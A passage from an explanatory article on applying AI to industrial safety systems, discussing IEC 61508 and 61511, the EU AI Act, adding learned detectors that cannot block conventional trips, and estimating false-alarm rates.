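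Others see the same gap as an obstacle to progress. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), written before the Act became law, argues that the Act could make critical infrastructure more sustainable by allowing AI in an industry where it was previously forbidden. The paper's examples are AI systems that fall under IEC 61508. Lundteigen also accepts that training could prepare an AI for more situations than a conventional safety system covers, but she warns about incomplete data and performance that declines over time.

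The savings reported so far barely support this complaint. The cooling trials and the Yokkaichi column saved energy with AI outside the safety functions, where IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 already allow it. Owners who have heard that the standard forbids AI, and don't check which uses the entry covers, may be a bigger obstacle to such projects.

The complaint is stronger where no simple sensor can detect the danger. A camera with a neural network might notice a person inside a robot's work area or a vapour cloud drifting from a tank, which a pressure switch can't do. Requirements for such a system are hard to write. ISO/IEC gives the example of a vehicle that has to detect every pedestrian, including someone in a wheelchair. But it also cites standards that define person detection by the number of pixels or measurements and a stated tolerance, regardless of the software used. Developers could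 use that approach to turn a vague goal into a test that a learned component can pass or fail.

Owners can gather evidence without waiting for a new standard by adding a learned detector that can stop the process but can't block the conventional trip. ISO/IEC assigns level C to AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The owner would claim no credit for the detector in the safety calculation, so if it missed a danger, the plant would still have its existing protection.

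False alarms could still make the arrangement impractical. A camera system that checks a tank once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. Even if only one check in a million gave a false alarm, the system would stop the pump needlessly about 32 times a year. The owner could first have the detector only sound an alarm, and connect it to the pump later if false alarms prove rare enough to accept.
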